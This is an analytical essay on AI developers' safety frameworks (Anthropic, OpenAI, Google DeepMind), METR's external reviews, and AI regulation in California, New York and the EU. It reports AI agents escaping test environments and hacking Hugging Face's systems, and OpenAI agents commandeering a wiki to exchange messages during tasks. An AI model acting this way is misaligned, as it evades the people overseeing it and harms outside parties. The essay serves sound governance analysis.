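A British offshore operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years, and HSE must accept any major change to it. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, ten to twenty times as often as the offshore minimum. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

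But AI models can change more in three months than a platform does in five years. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The older model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours, and the newer one could complete about half of those that take about twelve hours.

Outside reviewers take longer than the company. Anthropic's policy is to ask them to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion. METR published its review on 8 May, after Anthropic had revised its framework twice.

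METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the part of the August report on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after that date and four days before the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR was also carrying out a larger investigation, which may explain some of the delay. Such a review can still expose bad reasoning that would affect later models, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the latest one.

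### Is AI progress speeding up?

METR's larger investigation examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed the uncertainty and said 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace would not be surprising.

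The main public evidence is an index combining scores on many tests, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR also guessed that AI's help with research accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

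Much of the case is secret because the agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although METR took no payment for the work. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, saying on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed.

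AI progress is accelerating when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from released models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. A regulator who waits for products to reach the market would therefore learn of the change late.

### What double speed does to a six-month gap

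At twice the old pace, the six months between risk reports bring as much progress as a year used to. The table shows the same calculation for METR's whole range.

| Pace compared with before | Earlier progress that fits into a six-month gap | Gap that would hold six months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7.8 months | 4.6 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 2 months |

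The real gap can be slightly longer, because a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Just before the next report, the information could be seven months old. If progress is twice as fast as before, that equals fourteen months of progress at the earlier pace.

Reporting every three months would cancel out a doubling. Anthropic used to test its models on a three-month cycle, but in 2024 it moved to six because the shorter cycle made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. AI could help write tests faster, but so far it seems better at building models than at working out how to evaluate them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

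### Models are getting harder to measure

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The twelve-hour estimate above had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly every task in METR's test set. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

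The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found across 228 tasks that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is awkward for safety frameworks, because whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on how capable that particular model is, which a reliable trend does not establish.

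The tests may also exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with estimates from developers' internal data. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If real research is that much harder for AI than the tests suggest, regulators have more time than METR's estimate implies, but they would still need a better way to tell when a model had become dangerous.

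### Shorter gaps or slower releases

Reviews tied to technical progress instead of the calendar happen sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's 2024 framework did this in part, by calling for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic's current promise of extra analyses works similarly, but the company decides for itself whether a model is different enough to need one.

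The other way is to slow down until the reviewers catch up. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. That would be long enough for a reviewer who finished within 30 days but not for one who took 113. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic also said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

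Anthropic's pause resembles the one biologists called for in 1974, but Berg and his colleagues asked every laboratory to stop the risky experiments, while Anthropic's covers only its own releases. It does not stop the company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

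## What do AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to, and what does the law add?

The leading developers' safety frameworks commit them mainly to testing their models, keeping certain protections in place and publishing what they find. Executives still decide whether to go ahead, and all three frameworks described below allow for weaker precautions if competitors are careless. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but no official has to approve the framework, and the company can weaken it. The European Union can also challenge the safety measures themselves, but it doesn't approve them before a model's release either.

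### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still the current version in early December 2026. It sets four capability thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
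- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A model could stand in for the few hundred leading specialists whose help a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon with consequences like those of Covid-19 or worse.
- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
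- **Automated research.** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automation is plausibly a large part of why AI progress has doubled in speed.

Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly improvement. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold improvement in one year and an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in two. At double speed, the 81-fold improvement takes only one year.

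It is hard to tell when a model crosses some of these thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. The company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

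In May 2025 Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by turning on stricter safeguards without proof that they were necessary. The choice was cautious, and the burden was manageable. If crossing a threshold would instead force a company to stop work for a year, it would have a strong incentive to decide that its model fell just short. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. German banks had a similar incentive to underestimate risk when their own estimates set their capital requirements.

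### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two are close for known weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including software that blocks dangerous requests and controls on who can get exemptions. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

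The gap is much wider for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that:

- not even attackers backed by the most capable governments could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models
- its own staff, including the chief executive, could not do so either
- the models themselves are unlikely to cause one on their own initiative.

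At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. These steps are useful, but a company could take all of them and still be unable to make the argument.

Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor is careless.

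The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that could get past its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could clearly have failed, which makes it more informative than a general promise to improve, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

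### Who approves the risk reports?

Anthropic's specialists draft each risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether its assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, receive the decision afterwards.

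The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra approval is sensible because a company with careless competitors can use this argument to excuse almost anything.

Anthropic must get an external review of a report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can ask for a review at any other time, and Anthropic has arranged some reviews voluntarily.

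The rules for choosing reviewers are better than those for Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic also looks for organisations that do not depend on its business. But it still chooses the reviewers, and it can remove confidential information from what they publish.

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, but it was unclear whether this made a review compulsory. In the safety document for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the first is about the company's overall progress and the second is about a single model. The review rule applies to models, so Anthropic could arguably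 meet the threshold as a company without having to call in a reviewer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside organisation to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The auditors of British military safety cases had a similarly narrow job before the Nimrod fire. Anthropic's staff may be a better safeguard, since at least 200 of them receive the full risk report and can report breaches anonymously.

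### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. The table shows what the change means for a model that dramatically speeds up AI research.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
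|---|---|---|
| Security | At least enough to stop government-level attackers from stealing the model | Research towards better security; the old standard is now roughly what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
| Argument for safety | Anthropic expected to have to explain how it had made the risks from models with harmful goals acceptable | A report on how large the risks are and whether the benefits justify them |
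| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 policy allowed this exception only in an extreme emergency, but the second version widened it. Anthropic did not correct the impression that its promise was binding, and some people stopped trusting its commitments when it dropped this one.

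Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem. A safeguard against helping terrorists is worth less if they can get the same help from another company's model, whereas a guard on a power press protects its users whatever other factories do. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also points out that nobody can yet meet the highest security standard proposed by RAND, an American research organisation, and that meeting it would probably take government help.

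Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they have several objections:

- The promise raised the cost to Anthropic's reputation of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a more convincing alarm than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.
- Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them.
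- Anthropic could have promised more that did not depend on its competitors, such as a minimum level of safety staffing, or board approval before it releases very capable models.
- If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since partly answered the last objection by calling for legislation.

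Despite their objections, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. They thought it better to drop a promise openly than to leave in place one that the company would probably not honour, and they valued the new risk reports. Anthropic also kept its existing protections. The old promise might have led it to pause, but the footnote would have released it from that promise when competition was fiercest.

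The collective-action argument convincingly explains why one company won't promise to stop alone. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. North Sea oil companies did not have this problem because they all needed an accepted safety case by the same date in 1995. An operator that spent money on a safer platform knew its competitors would have to meet the same requirement.

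A company can still slow down without having promised to. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's current pause on new releases, which Eadicicco reported in November, is voluntary, and the company's framework lets it end the pause whenever it chooses.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

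OpenAI sets two capability levels for the dangers it tracks, which include biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a model with "High" capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, which is a firmer commitment than Anthropic now makes.

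Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, it promised to test models for early signs that they were approaching a level. If a model reached one, the company would write a safety case before general release and, for some dangers, also before using the model widely inside the company.

| | What triggers action? | What must happen? | Who can waive it? |
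|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company judges that it has reached a threshold | It keeps its promised protections and publishes its assessment | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and trust must also approve if the case relies on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | A model reaches High or Critical | Safeguards come before release, and for Critical models also during development | Senior management decides; the board can overrule it |
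| Google DeepMind | Tests show that a model is near or at a critical level | The company plans a response and writes a safety case before general release | An internal governance body judges whether the safety case is adequate |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a group of internal safety leaders at OpenAI recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decision. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to check first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The exception that Anthropic moved from a footnote to the centre of its policy is therefore common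 in the industry.

These frameworks can still lead a company to take expensive precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure its research systems and monitor its models' reasoning more widely. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

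OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during those weeks. A company that revises its rules just as a model reaches the highest level could be learning from experience or loosening them to accommodate the product. Under a voluntary framework, the company decides which changes are justified.

### How good are the documents?

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in older hazardous industries. The lowest score was 8%, and no framework scored much more than a third. A company that combined the best practice on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would have scored only a little over half.

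Every company could therefore have improved its framework a good deal by copying its competitors, but it would still have missed nearly half of the marks. Few companies specified in their frameworks how much risk they would accept, for example as a yearly probability of a given number of deaths. Many offshore operators did calculate such figures in their safety cases, although some estimates were doubtful.

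SaferAI graded the documents, not the companies' conduct, which may be better or worse than what they wrote. The grades also came before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. Some of the criteria may be too demanding for a new technology, since a precise estimate of a risk that nobody knows how to measure could mislead people more than an admission of ignorance. Still, a company can hardly be held to a promise it never wrote down, so the low scores matter more once the law begins to enforce these documents.

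### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover topics such as capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security against theft and the use of models inside the company.

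Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The law specifies which topics a framework must cover, but not how safe the models must be, and no one has to approve the framework. A company must keep the promises in its framework, but it can remove one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, a company that promised to have outsiders test every model before release would break the law by skipping a test, but it could legally delete the promise this way. The law may also encourage vague promises, because they are harder to break.

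A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of its legally enforceable document. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework covers some dangers that the voluntary policy no longer does, including cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. But promises made only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to some statements a company makes outside its compliance framework.

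The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer covered and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A lawsuit from the attorney general would also bring bad publicity, and each violation would bring a separate penalty. But the research on workplace inspections suggests that penalties matter, and a company that stands to earn billions from a new model could treat the penalty as a minor expense.

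### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a goal-based duty somewhat like the general duties in Britain's 1974 Act. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's.

New York's law, like California's, requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but the developer does not need approval for it and can change it later. New York is stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. If that office reads every framework, it might learn to spot weak ones, even without the power to reject them. Illinois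 has also passed a law that requires developers to follow their frameworks.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act adds duties that companies cannot rewrite. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

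A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also report on a new model's risks before selling it, and may sell it only if they judge those risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

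The company still sets its own standard of acceptable risk, and the AI Office does not have to approve the framework before a model goes on sale. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

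A company can weaken its framework in Europe only if its remaining precautions still satisfy the Act. How much protection this gives depends on whether the Commission has the staff to judge the company's argument and acts before the next model replaces the one under review.

### Promises and pressure in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

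An executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the federal government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An analysis published by Lawfare in October called the result a de facto licensing system.

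Such a system can stop a release, which no published framework or American state law guarantees. But a company cannot prepare for a test that officials have not described, and the public cannot tell whether a refusal was related to safety. Political pressure is also a concern, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were asked to report informally to a White House office.

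### How close is this to enforced self-regulation?

| Arrangement | Must anyone approve the framework? | Can a company weaken it and still comply? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Yes | Voluntary self-regulation |
| Federal access before release | No, though officials have forced a withdrawal | Yes, as far as the published terms go | Voluntary on paper, closer to licensing in practice |
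| California | No | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | Management-based regulation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | Yes, on similar terms | Management-based regulation |
| European Union | No, but the Commission can order changes | Only if it still meets the duties in the Act | Between management-based and enforced self-regulation |

California punishes companies for breaching their own rules, although nobody has approved those rules. Braithwaite wanted an agency to approve such rules before the law enforced them. California's officials are in much the same position as the American meat inspectors who could not judge whether a plant's plan was any good.

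Requiring approval would also have drawbacks. Braithwaite's mining officials took far longer to review unusual plans than ordinary ones, and every AI framework is unusual. An agency that had to approve each of Anthropic's revisions since February might have delayed improvements, such as the trust's new power to request external reviews. A regulator could avoid much of this delay by requiring approval only for changes that weaken a framework. It would still have to decide which changes do so, and that can be hard to judge when a company revises its definition of a capability threshold.

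## Have AI developers kept to their frameworks, and can outsiders tell?

Outsiders often can't tell whether AI developers have kept to their frameworks. Three disputes in 2026 depended on what a framework's wording meant, what a company privately expected, and whether the rules covered a test at all, and none has produced a clear public answer. The evaluator METR now sees far more inside Anthropic than it did a year ago. But Anthropic removed from the largest of METR's reviews most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

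### An ambiguous rule at OpenAI

In early February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, the company may have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

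OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked that autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

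Outsiders can't settle the argument about autonomy without an agreed way to measure it, but they can judge the timing more easily. OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule alongside the model that benefited from it, although it could have clarified the rule beforehand. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, an agency would have read the rule before approving it and could have asked what it meant. In California, the first official interpretation may come only when the attorney general sues a company.

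The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors often keep investigations confidential for good reasons, but this means other developers with similar wording in their frameworks cannot tell whether the state accepts OpenAI's reading.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The criticism is fair if OpenAI broke its rule, but if the rule was ambiguous, the case suggests that a badly written promise can protect a company better than a clear one.

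### When did Anthropic reach its research threshold?

A company can reach Anthropic's automated-research threshold without replacing its researchers if automation has plausibly helped to double the speed of AI progress. A doubling counts if Anthropic can "observe or expect" it. The new pace must be twice the rate the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

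The company's public position changed within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report, covering the period to 15 July | AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 5 November | METR's review of that report | The July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain |
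| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for investors | The company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic was less certain in private than its August report suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the confidential version that METR read. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

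The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty, which matters a great deal when an estimate is so close to the threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that the answer was no, while the private version supported an answer closer to "perhaps".

The word "expect" makes it harder to say whether Anthropic recognised the threshold late, because its policy doesn't specify how soon the expected doubling must come. A company that forecasts a doubling in a year could declare the threshold met today or wait until the doubling is closer. Since the November decision rested on expectations, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic began to expect a doubling. Its July estimate was already close to two and its models were improving, so it might well have expected a doubling by then, but the public evidence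 does not establish that. In an early November comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

An earlier decision might have made little practical difference, because METR was already examining the company and the framework would not have required a pause. But the public would have learned sooner that Anthropic expected AI progress to double in speed. Zinner notes that the company's previous filing had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such filings, which gives them a strong reason to be precise.

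### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general say that OpenAI failed to check that the test environment was isolated, and that it identified its own agents as the source of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI.

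OpenAI may not have broken its framework, which requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. Until 1 September, OpenAI had not announced that any model had reached Critical, so by its own classification that requirement did not yet apply.

The framework has a serious weakness because a company learns how dangerous a model is by testing it. The riskiest tests may therefore take place before the company has assigned the level that would require better protection. Tests need precautions suited to what the model might be able to do, just as an engineer who doesn't know a tank's strength tests it with nobody nearby.

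California's reporting rules did not cover the intrusion either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself revealed the incident, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Senate Bill 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Offshore regulators learned a great deal from leaks that never caught fire, and AI regulators could learn similarly from containment failures that hurt nobody. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

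The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. None of them was from California, whose attorney general enforces Senate Bill 53, and they relied on other laws. They said OpenAI might have violated state and federal statutes, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to:

- preserve its records of the intrusion, of any earlier ones and of any staff concerns about safeguards during testing
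- make sure that no employee suffered for legally protected whistleblowing
- stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way.

The letter relies largely on press reports, so it is better evidence of what the attorneys general wanted than of what happened inside OpenAI. They demanded that OpenAI stop testing, but it needs such tests to find out whether a model has reached High or Critical, and a long halt could leave it releasing models whose abilities it did not understand. A halt only until OpenAI had fixed the test environment would be easier to defend.

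The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked them how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, Europe has a gap like California's, even though the Commission has much stronger powers over models on the market.

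### What companies reveal about themselves

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a possible lapse in its protections against biological weapons. For eleven months, the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's framework allows exemptions for trusted users, so whether the company broke its promise depends on how carefully it chose and supervised the contractors.

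In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered Anthropic's report a moderately positive sign overall, although some of its contents alarmed him. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. His judgement assumes that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst mistakes, and readers can't check this independently.

OpenAI was slower to reveal one incident. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages while working on tasks. The incident became public in early September 2026, but OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. The delay matters even if the harm was small, because other developers could have looked for the same behaviour in their own tests had they known earlier.

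Known lapses are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Better reporting similarly made Britain's record on minor offshore leaks look worse, but regulators there could still track the serious ones. There is no comparable count of serious AI incidents that every developer must report on the same terms.

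### What METR can see and publish

METR's reviews are the best outside evidence on Anthropic's safety claims. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read both redacted and unredacted drafts. The terms of its reviews have varied a good deal since, as its later work shows.

| Work in 2026 | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days with the model | METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text |
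| Review of the August report's section on misaligned models, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | The private report, scores for unreleased models, training data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could reveal that it had done so |
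| Embedded team, from October | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis |

The September terms come from METR (2026), which was not paid for its assessment. METR relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, so it could have missed a problem that the company had overlooked or left out.

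The October review had the tightest restrictions on publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work relatively lightweight. They made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions. The company didn't use its veto, but its right to do so makes favourable reviews less informative. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of which find serious faults, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, of which 25% are critical instead of 40%. The overall impression would be too favourable even if every published review were accurate.

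METR has published criticism, which is some reassurance. Its May review of the February risk report found problems with a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic had reached a sound conclusion without adequate support, and an outside reader could spot this without seeing the company's most sensitive information.

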